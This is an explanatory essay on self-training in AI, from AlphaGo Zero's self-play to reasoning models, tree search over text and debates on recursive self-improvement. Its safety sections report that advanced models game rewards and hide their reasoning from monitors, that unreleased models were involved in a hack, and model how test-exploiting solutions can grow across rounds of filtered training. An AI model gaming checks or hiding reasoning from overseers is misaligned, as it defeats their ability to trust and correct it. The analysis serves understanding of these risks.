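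Todd thought reinforcement learning could be scaled up a lot. He put the cost of DeepSeek's at about $1 million and said the leading companies could spend a thousand times as much. DeepSeek later reported spending about a fifth of that on R1-Zero, which leaves even more room to scale. He expected models to move from doctoral-level problems to those of a working researcher, and then perhaps to ideas nobody has had. Since AI research happens on computers and has measurable results, he thought the cycle of self-training might also speed up the research that drives it.

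Todd cites an estimate that Epoch AI made in 2023, before reasoning models, that letting a language model think 100,000 times longer might be worth 1,000 times as much training. In Hex, by Jones's rule, 1,000 times as much training is worth only about 3,400 times as much search (15 × 15 × 15). If both figures are roughly right, extra thinking helps a language model much less than extra search helps a Hex player. Both figures involve large extrapolations, so the comparison is only suggestive. When a reader objected that accuracy rises only with the logarithm of thinking time, Todd agreed that longer thinking is not explosive in itself. He said it mainly makes more advanced abilities available a year or two early.

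A loop like Todd's also needs a steady supply of harder problems with answers that can be checked. Singh and colleagues ran much the same loop on a fixed set of problems, and the gains nearly stopped after two rounds. With new problems at the right level, the model could probably keep improving for much longer, but its progress would then depend on whoever or whatever supplies the problems and checks the answers.

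### Silver and Sutton: learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people can make a system competent at many things, but think it is unlikely to make one superhuman, because new theorems and scientific discoveries are not in the data yet. They also argue that any fixed method of producing artificial data will fall behind as the system learning from it gets better. The data has to improve with the learner, as it does when a program plays Go against itself.

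"Welcome to the Era of Experience" divides the history of AI into three periods. In the era of simulation, programs such as AlphaZero learned from their own experience and discovered new strategies, but only in closed environments with a precisely defined reward. In the era of human data, language models were far more general but could not discover knowledge for themselves. The paper predicts that an era of experience will combine this generality with the ability to discover new knowledge.

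Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check them. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want future systems to differ from the language models of the time in four ways:

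- They would keep learning over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment, as well as through text.
- Their rewards would come from the results of their actions.
- They would plan by predicting those results, and might reason in forms that are more efficient than human language.

The change in rewards is the most relevant to the comparison with AlphaGo. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of their answers. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe without baking it. A model trained on such scores can't discover a better recipe that the expert doesn't appreciate. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the reward measures the result. Silver and Sutton call this a grounded reward and suggest many others, including exam results, energy consumption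 and the strength of a new material.

A model that learns only from human thought may also inherit its mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine systems trained on the ideas of earlier periods, which would have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits 5,000 years ago and Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People got past those ideas by doing experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system would have to do the same.

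A grounded signal can still reward the wrong thing. For example, a health assistant rewarded for lowering the user's resting heart rate could recommend a drug instead of exercise. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should choose and combine the signals according to what the user wants, and that feedback on the user's satisfaction should then be used to correct the network. People would still influence the reward, but a small amount of their feedback would guide a great deal of learning.

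The essay presents DeepSeek's work on reasoning models as another early sign of the new era, because DeepSeek replaced expert solutions with solutions the model generated itself. AlphaProof also began with human proofs. Reasoning models therefore partly meet the essay's standards. They learn from their own attempts, but people usually choose the problems and supply the answers.

### Ineffable Intelligence

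By 2026 Silver's view had hardened. In an April interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said he thought the plan to reach superintelligence through language models would fail. He compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel.

Silver had left DeepMind and become a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a new London company, that January. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history. Four of the six cofounders who joined later had worked at DeepMind. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II.

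Huang and Lin are partners at Sequoia Capital, which invested in Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, they describe the company's plan to build a system that learns everything from its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual discoveries, with no pretraining. This plan goes well beyond AlphaProof and is much closer to AlphaGo Zero.

The funding shows that investors take Silver seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside games. Ineffable had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

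### Sutton on synthetic data

Sutton's objection to language models differs from Silver's. In September 2025 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* summarised it as the claim that they are a dead end because they cannot learn on the job. In August 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton also called the use of synthetic data, meaning training material that computers generate to supplement human text, "just a big mistake". He had recently founded Oak Lab with Javed, a former student, to build systems that never stop learning.

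His argument rests on what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any system in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Any simulation will therefore leave out most of what matters, and a system has to keep learning about whatever part of the world it is in. Javed added that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is worth generating. For example, experts would have to work out how to simulate echolocation before a drone could learn it from synthetic data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not have to wait for them.

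The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation and done well. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and repaired them whenever they failed to match real roads. He wants the system to build and correct its own simulator.

Sutton and Javed are less strict than Ineffable about where learning starts. Javed said any amount of pretraining is fine if the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and that people will probably copy robots that have already learned a lot instead of training each one from scratch. He felt vindicated by AlphaZero, but said the result could have gone either way. He criticizes today's language models because ordinary use doesn't change their parameters.

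The criticism of synthetic data therefore applies only in part to reasoning models. It applies best when developers have a model write textbooks or when they build a simulator by hand. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result is closer to what Sutton calls experience because it comes from outside the model. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data ...* similarly argues that the objection is weakest for mathematics and code because their answers can be checked. It also cites research in which model collapse occurred when synthetic data replaced human data, but not when the two accumulated together.

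Javed's point about human judgement applies more widely, since people at AI companies still choose most of the problems and write many of the verifiers.

The big world hypothesis also weakens the case for following AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero learned in a perfect simulator, which people could write because the rules of Go describe the game completely. If no simulator can capture the real world, systems that learn there will lack much of what made AlphaGo Zero's training so efficient. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing programs never moved from closed problems to open-ended ones. They expect grounded rewards to make this possible, but have not yet shown it at scale.

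Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that imitation and learning from experience complement each other. AlphaGo's history is consistent with this, since AlphaGo Master started from human games and still beat top professionals.

### Go as a special case

Some people draw a more sceptical lesson from AlphaGo. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026, Eric Jang said that much of its success depended on the structure of Go. A computer can settle the result of any finished game, and the legal moves are few enough for a tree search to compare. He contrasted this with a business negotiation, which doesn't divide neatly into a tree of moves. He thought mathematics was closer to Go, because a mathematician can often back up and see which lines of argument look promising.

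Jang doesn't think that the method is useless elsewhere. He described how programs for StarCraft and for Dota 2, another video game, managed without tree search, which is hard to run in such games:

1. Choose a strong opponent and keep it fixed.
2. Train a separate policy just to beat that opponent, using ordinary reinforcement learning.
3. Use that policy's choices as targets for the main network when it faces the same opponent.
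4. Repeat with a range of opponents, so that the main network learns to cope with all of them.

Self-play can therefore work without AlphaGo's search. But these games still have a clear winner, and a program can always play against earlier versions of itself.

Having a winner in every game matters most at the start of training. Two random players still finish a game of Go, and one of them wins, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. A network that produces random text learns almost nothing from having its answers checked against a key. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would match a particular ten-word answer about once in 10^47 attempts. In practice, training on human text gets a reasoning model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. Ineffable has to find another way to reach that point, perhaps by starting with simple tasks that give frequent feedback.

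Theory also explains why a copy of oneself makes such a good opponent in Go. Web Directions' *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a set of notes on an interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, states that self-play in two-player zero-sum games converges to the minimax strategy, which guarantees the best result a player can be sure of against any opponent. A program that practises only against itself can therefore become hard for anyone to beat. The guarantee doesn't extend to most other situations, and Latent Space, which published the interview, titled one part of it "Why Self-Play Breaks Down Beyond Go and Chess". For example, two copies of a program that practise dividing ten dollars might always agree on nine and one, then fail to agree with a stranger who expects five.

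Several people who replied to Gwern asked where the feedback would come from. One pointed out that a game of chess or Go is eventually won or lost, and that running a program or checking a formal proof gives a similar verdict. But they could not see how to judge a summary of a book, or a proof written in English. Without that feedback, a later model might think for a long time and give a worse answer than its first guess.

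Another reader suggested training a second model to judge whether each step is likely to lead to a correct answer. The first reader replied that the system could then not improve beyond what the second model had learned, unless it received outside feedback. For summaries, the second reader proposed testing how well a model could reconstruct the book from the summary alone. This would produce a score, but the summary that preserves the most detail may not be the one people want to read.

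Others in the discussion pointed out that answers can be hard to check. A model can make hundreds of predictions about a biology experiment in a day, but testing each one may take months in a laboratory. For some questions, such as how an economy would have developed under a different policy, nobody can find out the answer. A climate researcher described the same problem to Todd. In climate science, feedback is slow and scientists dispute which methods to use, so it isn't clear what a reasoning model would train on.

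Todd agreed that this matters. He said it was still uncertain how well reinforcement learning would work with weaker signals, and how far skill at checkable tasks would carry over to other tasks. He thought some of it did carry over, since o1 had also improved at law.

This objection is now much weaker in mathematics, where programs such as AlphaProof can learn from a proof checker without an answer key. It remains strong for work that only people can judge or that takes years to show results.

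### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down largely to three questions of fact.

**Search.** Gwern's loop works like AlphaGo Zero's only if extra thinking finds clearly better solutions than the model's usual ones and training can build them into the next model. Jang doubts that AlphaGo's form of search suits language, because text has so many possible continuations that the search would rarely visit the same one twice, but he says the question is open. Silver and Sutton want systems to look ahead with a learned model of the world.

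Gwern's and Todd's arguments both depend on each model solving problems that its predecessor could not. If training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough attempts, progress from one model to the next will slow as those problems run out. Silver and Sutton expect models that learn mainly from human thought to stay within its limits until they can test ideas against the world.

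**Verification.** Todd expects weaker signals to slow reinforcement learning but not stop it. Silver and Sutton think the world has plenty of signals and the hard part is choosing among them. The readers who questioned Gwern doubted that most valuable work has any signal as reliable as the result of a Go game.

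## Why improvement without outside data worries people

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn things that people don't know. Others find this alarming, because a system that strengthens itself without outside data might get beyond human control as well as human knowledge. Their argument combines five claims, and some of them could be true without the others:

- Human writing limits what a model can learn, and training on its own output removes the limit.
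- Good human text is running short, which would slow progress, and self-generated data removes this brake.
- A company can use its strongest models to train others without ever releasing them.
- People can inspect a dataset that people made, but not millions of solutions that a model wrote.
- A model with a mistaken goal may pass it on to its successors in a stronger form.

### Whether human writing sets a limit

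A model trained only to predict human text is unlikely to become much better than the people who wrote it, and people can usually follow its work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to be able to trick them. Many current safety methods would then stop working.

But the limit applies only to systems trained purely by imitation. AlphaGo Master also started from human games, then surpassed professionals by learning from games it played against itself.

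However, self-generated data may not remove every limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) share Silver and Sutton's view that a model inherits the limits of the ideas in its training data. They doubt that a model with only the science known before Newton could work out general relativity. A model would also have to test any new idea against the physical world, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a chemical reaction.

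Mathematics doesn't have this delay. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Researchers dispute how much of such ability comes from self-training, but a model that starts from human text can go beyond it. The claim is therefore strongest where a computer can check the work, and weakest where progress depends on slow experiments.

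### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero revived an old debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether a single AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because ability depends on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised parts, which one project can't quickly replace.

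Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's position. The program was stronger than earlier versions even though it used none of the knowledge about Go that people had built up over centuries. A single laboratory had built it from a simple design, without relying on other companies for the parts. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. Yudkowsky himself had lost money betting against such fast progress.

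In the earlier debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had relied mainly on the idea that an AI system could improve its own design. AlphaGo Zero hadn't done that, so he concluded that very fast gains might not require it. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He said Hanson could still argue that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would learn slowly, but he wanted people to state that assumption openly and look for evidence against it.

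Hanson replied that rapid progress in a narrow field is common and is weak evidence about a system that would have to compete with the whole economy. He argued that programmers have long had simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the hard part is managing the combination. He had made a related argument in *How different AGI software*, written after earlier progress in Go, that large single innovations are rare and most value comes from many small ones.

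One reader suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. Language models have largely done this, since companies improved them for years by training similar networks with more data and computing power. Yudkowsky later said that general systems had needed even less complexity than he expected.

But Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge matters. Language models became general by training on an enormous amount of human writing, and people still prepare many of the problems and verifiers used to train them. No company has started from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go, and built a system that works across a wide range of subjects.

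### Self-training and recursive self-improvement

The most extreme fears involve recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving AI systems. Self-training doesn't necessarily involve this. AlphaGo Zero's network improved for 40 days, but the learning algorithm DeepMind had written stayed the same. A recursive system might also write a better algorithm or choose better experiments, making the next round of improvement faster.

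A simple model shows why this matters. Write C for a system's capability. If capability grows at a constant percentage rate k, then

dC/dt = kC,

and C doubles at regular intervals. If the percentage rate also rises in proportion to C, then

dC/dt = kC², which gives C = C₀ / (1 − kC₀t),

where C₀ is the starting capability. This becomes infinite at time t = 1/(kC₀). Nothing real can do that, and Genewein and colleagues note that natural systems usually run into limits long before. Self-training on a fixed task has so far done the opposite of accelerating. Singh and colleagues' gains nearly stopped after two rounds, and every player that Jones trained in Hex eventually levelled off.

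Definitions of recursive improvement differ. Genewein and colleagues count AlphaZero's training as recursive improvement because a better network guided the search better, which produced better training data for the network. They compare this to human culture, in which each generation learns from the books and tools of the last. They distinguish it from improvement in the code or hardware design, which they compare to genetic evolution. By their definition, DeepSeek's use of one model's solutions to train the next is also recursive.

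*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a September 2026 survey by Wen, argues that repeated optimisation is not enough for recursive self-improvement, because the system must also get better at producing further gains. Studies have shown that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. They have not shown unrestricted self-improvement, or improvement that reliably speeds up. The survey lists feedback quality and the need for independent testing among the main constraints. Genewein and colleagues also think the process could stall if tests don't improve as fast as the systems.

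AI already speeds up AI research in another way, by doing some of the work. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that this is too high, because a company with more productive researchers will also give them more computing power. He uses a model in which

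progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If AI did the work of nine extra researchers for every human one, research labour would be ten times as large and progress about 3.5 times as fast. If computing power also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50% after allowing for the added computing power.

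This loop doesn't depend on self-training. A model trained only on human text could still speed up research by writing code and running experiments.

### From a shortage of text to a shortage of computing power

The models companies want to train are growing faster than the supply of new human text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that suitable text could run out within this decade. They think self-generated data could make up for much of the shortage if the model uses extra computation to improve its output before the next model trains on it.

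Better training text has been very valuable so far. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares small models trained with different combinations of the public text collections and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in the text made training 12.0 times as efficient, while improvements in the models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment was small and used fairly easy tests, but it suggests that a shortage of good text would slow progress.

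Reinforcement learning lets companies improve a model without more text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of figures published by Anthropic, compares the capabilities of several OpenAI models with their loss, which is their error in predicting text (lower is better).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
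| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss as each other, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores on Epoch's own index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and loosely links this to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But OpenAI didn't announce o1 until that September, so reasoning models probably explain only part of the change.

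Self-generated data also takes a lot of computing power to produce. By a common rule of thumb, writing one token takes about 2 operations per model parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If developers keep only correct solutions and a model has a success rate of p on a problem, it needs 1/p attempts, on average, for each correct solution. If all attempts are the same length, writing them takes (2/p) ÷ 6 = 1/(3p) times as much computing power as training on the correct one.

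| Success rate | Attempts per correct solution | Cost of writing ÷ cost of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 33 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 333 |

Generating attempts therefore takes most of the compute on hard problems, the ones that could teach the model something new. The gap between the compute used for attempts and for training is smaller for methods such as DeepSeek's that also learn from wrong attempts, provided that some attempts succeed. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network.

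Reliable verifiers may be even scarcer than computing power. Nobody knows how to produce frequent, accurate feedback on general intelligence beyond the human level, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. A company can buy more chips to generate more attempts, but the extra attempts won't help much if it can't tell which are good.

When models generate their own training data, the supply of outside data limits progress less, and progress depends more on chips and verifiers. This affects how people might deliberately slow AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't measure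 what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warns that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Tadepalli thinks his own result favours limits on the computing power used for research.

### Models that outsiders never see

Gwern expected companies to keep their best models private because using them to train successors would be worth more than selling access. In November 2026, Mills reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic did have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. She wrote that the companies held these models back because they had struggled to make them safe enough to release, and that some employees doubted they ever could. Staff were debating whether to use future models only inside the companies or to stop training new ones.

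Mills says that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards, and that advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. She does not attribute this behaviour to self-training. Reinforcement learning does use a model's own attempts, but a badly chosen reward could cause the same trouble even if people had written every problem.

An unreleased model can also do harm. Mills says that such models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. A spokesperson for Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

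The obvious remedy is to give outsiders more information and access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several independent organisations and give them about as much access as its own risk teams have.

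METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

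Companies could keep models secret whatever data they trained on. Self-training makes this secrecy more of a problem, mainly because companies can use a model they never release to generate valuable training data.

### Whether anyone can read the training data

Nobody has read the human-made datasets in full either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to read them. The model then produced about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning. Even if each one were 10,000 tokens long, reading them all at the same pace would take about 300 years. In both cases, people can only read samples and use programs to search the rest.

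Solutions a model writes itself are also easier to check in some ways. Each one answers a known problem, has usually been marked correct or incorrect, and may show the reasoning behind the answer. DeepSeek used this information to filter R1's training examples for readability as well as correctness.

The stronger form of the worry is that such checks can miss other things the output does. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can test whether it solves the cube, but that test wouldn't reveal whether it also uses the computer's memory to send out phone signals. It is much easier to verify that something achieves a goal than that it does nothing else. This is also true of a correct proof or working code, whoever wrote it, but it is more worrying when the writer is a capable model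 whose aims are unknown and whose output will train the next model.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agrees that this is a hard problem. He proposes using a smarter system as the overseer and giving it some access to the internal workings of the system it checks. He would also search for situations where the checked system is especially likely to behave badly. This search matters because a model could write harmless solutions throughout training and still act badly elsewhere.

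### How a mistaken goal could grow

Filtering can strengthen an unwanted habit if the habit helps solutions pass. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at programming problems exploit a flaw in the tests. These attempts pass 90% of the time, while honest ones pass 30%. The next model learns to imitate the accepted solutions, then attempts a new set of similar problems, and the process repeats. If the two pass rates stay the same, the odds of cheating triple each round.

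| Round of training | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that exploit the flaw | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% | 83% |

If cheating passed as often as honest work, its share would stay at 2%. Filtering therefore strengthens only the faults that make a solution more likely to pass the verifier. Developers can interrupt the process by fixing the tests, editing the solutions, or starting again from the base model, as DeepSeek did for R1.

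A mistaken goal is harder to deal with than a bad habit because it might not affect the solutions during training, which would leave the filter with nothing to remove. Experiments on inherited traits could test whether ordinary-looking solutions can still pass on the goal.

### The same loop as a way to keep systems aligned

Two days after Yudkowsky first posted his comments, Christiano drew a much more hopeful lesson from AlphaGo Zero. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) proposes using a similar loop to make AI systems more capable while keeping them aligned, meaning that they still try to do what people want.

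Christiano's starting point is that reinforcement learning makes a system pursue whatever reward it gets, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. In AlphaGo Zero's loop, the network learns to imitate the decisions of a better but slower version of itself. If that slower version wants the right things, then perhaps the network will too. The scheme works like this:

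1. Start with a fairly weak model that is close to being aligned, such as one that imitates a helpful person.
2. Let the model consult copies of itself, or think for longer, so that it makes better decisions. Christiano calls this amplification.
3. Train the model to reach the same decisions directly, without the extra work. This is distillation.
4. Repeat the process with the improved model.

For example, someone might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. One copy of the model could work out what the first medicine does, another could do the same for the second, and a third could look for interactions between the two. The model would then learn to give the combined answer in one step, which would let it tackle harder questions in the next round.

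| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Fast system | The network | The current model |
| Slow, better system | The network with tree search | Many copies of the model working together, or one thinking for longer |
| What the fast system learns | The moves that the search prefers | The decisions that the slow system makes |
| What keeps it on course | The rules, which decide who won | The good intentions of the starting model, if each step preserves them |

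Christiano doesn't think tree search would preserve alignment in the real world, because it would pursue a simple goal too single-mindedly. He thinks longer deliberation might, and could even make a well-meaning system more aligned. For that to work, each step must preserve alignment. One reader thought distillation would be the hardest step to make safe, since ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the new model learns the right intentions along with the right answers. The same reader quotes Christiano as saying his basic strategy has perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually working for advanced systems.

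The first of Yudkowsky's two objections in the MIRI document is that a group of well-meaning parts may not behave well as a whole. Suppose each copy works for only one day and can learn algebra in that time. Together the copies might produce an advanced method that none of them understands, so none could tell whether the system was using it for good or ill. Christiano agrees that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but he thinks misalignment comes from particular pressures during optimisation. He hopes to combine the parts without creating those pressures.

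Yudkowsky's other objection is that AlphaGo Zero had an outside signal to correct its mistakes, because every game had a winner. Without such a signal, a system that thinks for longer may settle on a wrong answer, and the next model will learn it. Christiano accepts that his scheme can't do better than a person who thinks for an unlimited time, but he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

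Reasoning models aren't a very good test of Christiano's idea. They learn from long chains of thought, but usually also from a reward, which he wanted to avoid. DeepSeek's reuse of R1-Zero's solutions comes closer to distillation, though DeepSeek kept only the solutions that passed an outside check.

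## Whether language models have anything like AlphaGo's search

In almost every position, AlphaGo Zero's search gave its network better move probabilities than its own to learn from. A reasoning model trained with RLVR usually gets one reward for a whole solution, which may be thousands of words long. Language models could learn much more from each attempt if they had a search as good as AlphaGo's. Several groups have tried to build such a search, with mixed results.

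### One useful move in 30,000

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang explains the difference with an example. Two equally strong Go programs play 100 games of 300 moves each, and program A wins by 51 games to 49. In one of its wins, A happens to play a better move than it normally would. In the other 99 games, neither program does anything new. A simple training method then has the network copy the winner's moves in each game. Half of the 30,000 moves are by winners, so the network copies about 15,000 moves but learns something new from only one of them.

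The score doesn't help find that move. Two identical programs would finish with an uneven score in about 92% of such matches, so a 51–49 result is no evidence that A played better.

The other moves do no harm on average, because equal players win and lose with the same moves and the updates roughly cancel. But they cancel only roughly, and the remaining noise can hide the useful move. Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and a certain move raises the chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/2 + d. Over n games in which the program plays that move, its average result is about 2d, while luck typically shifts the average by about 1/√n. For the signal to be twice the noise,

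2d = 2/√n, so n = 1/d².

A move that adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning takes about 100 games to detect, and a move that adds one point takes about 10,000. A search can find the same move from a single position without finishing a game, if its value estimates are good.

Jang doesn't claim that the simple method fails. With millions of games the useful moves stand out, as they did for the 2016 AlphaGo.

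### Credit for single steps

Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out that it is severe for reasoning models because the group-relative update gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

A reliable value function would solve much of the problem. If the model could estimate its chance of success after each step, the credit for a step would be the change in that estimate. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five, and one of its successful attempts goes like this:

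| Step | Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Credit with a value function | Credit from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the variables | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.80 |
| Finds a good substitution | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 | +0.80 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Notices and corrects the error | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| Gives the right answer | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.80 |

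The last column is the reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.20, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The sign error gets as much credit there as the substitution. The credits from the value function add up to 0.80 however accurate the intermediate estimates are, so a poor value function assigns the same total but gives it to the wrong steps.

Accurate value estimates are hard to learn. After the sign error, for example, the value function has to predict whether the model will go on to correct it. DeepSeek left out a value function partly for this reason. In Go, good players often agree on who is winning while dozens of moves remain.

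### Why text is hard to search

A Go player has at most 361 legal moves, while a language model may choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Go has at most about 10^51 sequences of 20 moves, but there are 10^100 sequences of 20 tokens, which is about one sentence. Most of these token sequences are nonsense that the model would never write, but a great many sensible sentences remain. Jang thinks AlphaGo's rule for choosing among moves may be too greedy for so many options, leading the model to obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

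Visit counts also stop being useful for training. AlphaGo Zero learned from each move's share of the visits, but Jang expects that a language model would almost never sample the same continuation twice. If it ran 1,600 simulations and wrote a different next sentence in each, every sentence would have one visit, and the visit shares would be a sample of what the model would have written anyway. Training on them would change nothing on average, by the calculation in the first section.

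Developers therefore divide a solution into steps, have the model propose a few candidates for each step, and search only among those. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a selection rule that is essentially AlphaGo Zero's and uses the language model's probability for a step as the prior. In *DeepSearch* (2025), which uses tree search during RLVR training, each step has 256 tokens and a solution has at most 16,384, so the tree can be about 64 steps deep. Longer steps left fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution.

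A reader commenting on *Planning in LLMs*, an essay on AlphaGo, raises the more basic difficulty that, for most subjects, a language model has no equivalent of the perfect simulator in which AlphaZero searched. Adding a sentence to a solution produces an exactly predictable text, but the text alone doesn't establish whether the sentence is true or brings the solution closer to working.

### DeepSeek's failed trial

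DeepSeek tried AlphaGo's approach early in the development of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the loop worked like this:

1. Prompt the model to divide its answer into steps, each marked with a tag.
2. Use MCTS, guided by a value model trained beforehand, to find answers to a set of questions.
3. Train both the language model and the value model on the questions and answers.
4. Repeat with the new models.

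DeepSeek limited how far its search could extend each node because there were too many possible continuations. This could leave the model stuck with poor solutions that were still better than similar ones. The value model guided every step of the search, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the model to keep improving. AlphaGo had depended on a value model that got better as training went on.

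DeepSeek also tried a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether one was right. The language model being trained also learned to exploit the reward model. The reward model was useful for ranking finished answers, but it wasn't worth the extra computation during reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek published no scores for either trial, so it's hard to know how badly each one failed. Guo and colleagues say their experience doesn't prove the methods can't work. They also say tree search can improve a model's answers when a good value model guides the search, but they couldn't get the gains to build up from one round of training to the next.

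### Changing how the search chooses

Some of the trouble may come from using AlphaGo's selection rule unchanged. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search with Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023. They tested it on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and on Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For comparison, they had the model write 32 separate solutions and used the search's value network to pick the best.

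| Accuracy | Small search | Medium search | Large search | Best of 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero's rule | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K, new rule | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% | |
| Game24, AlphaZero's rule | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% | 54.1% |
| Game24, new rule | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% | |

With AlphaZero's rule, the largest searches did worse than medium ones because they kept spending simulations on the few candidates that looked best early on. The new rule eliminates candidates in rounds. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, then the best four get two more each, and the best two of those get four more each. With this rule, accuracy kept rising as the search grew.

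The small searches also beat the 32 separate solutions while generating less text, so tree search can use a model more efficiently than repeated attempts. The advantage was under three points on GSM8K and about 20 on Game24, which is much more like a board game because it has few possible moves and arithmetic determines the result of each one.

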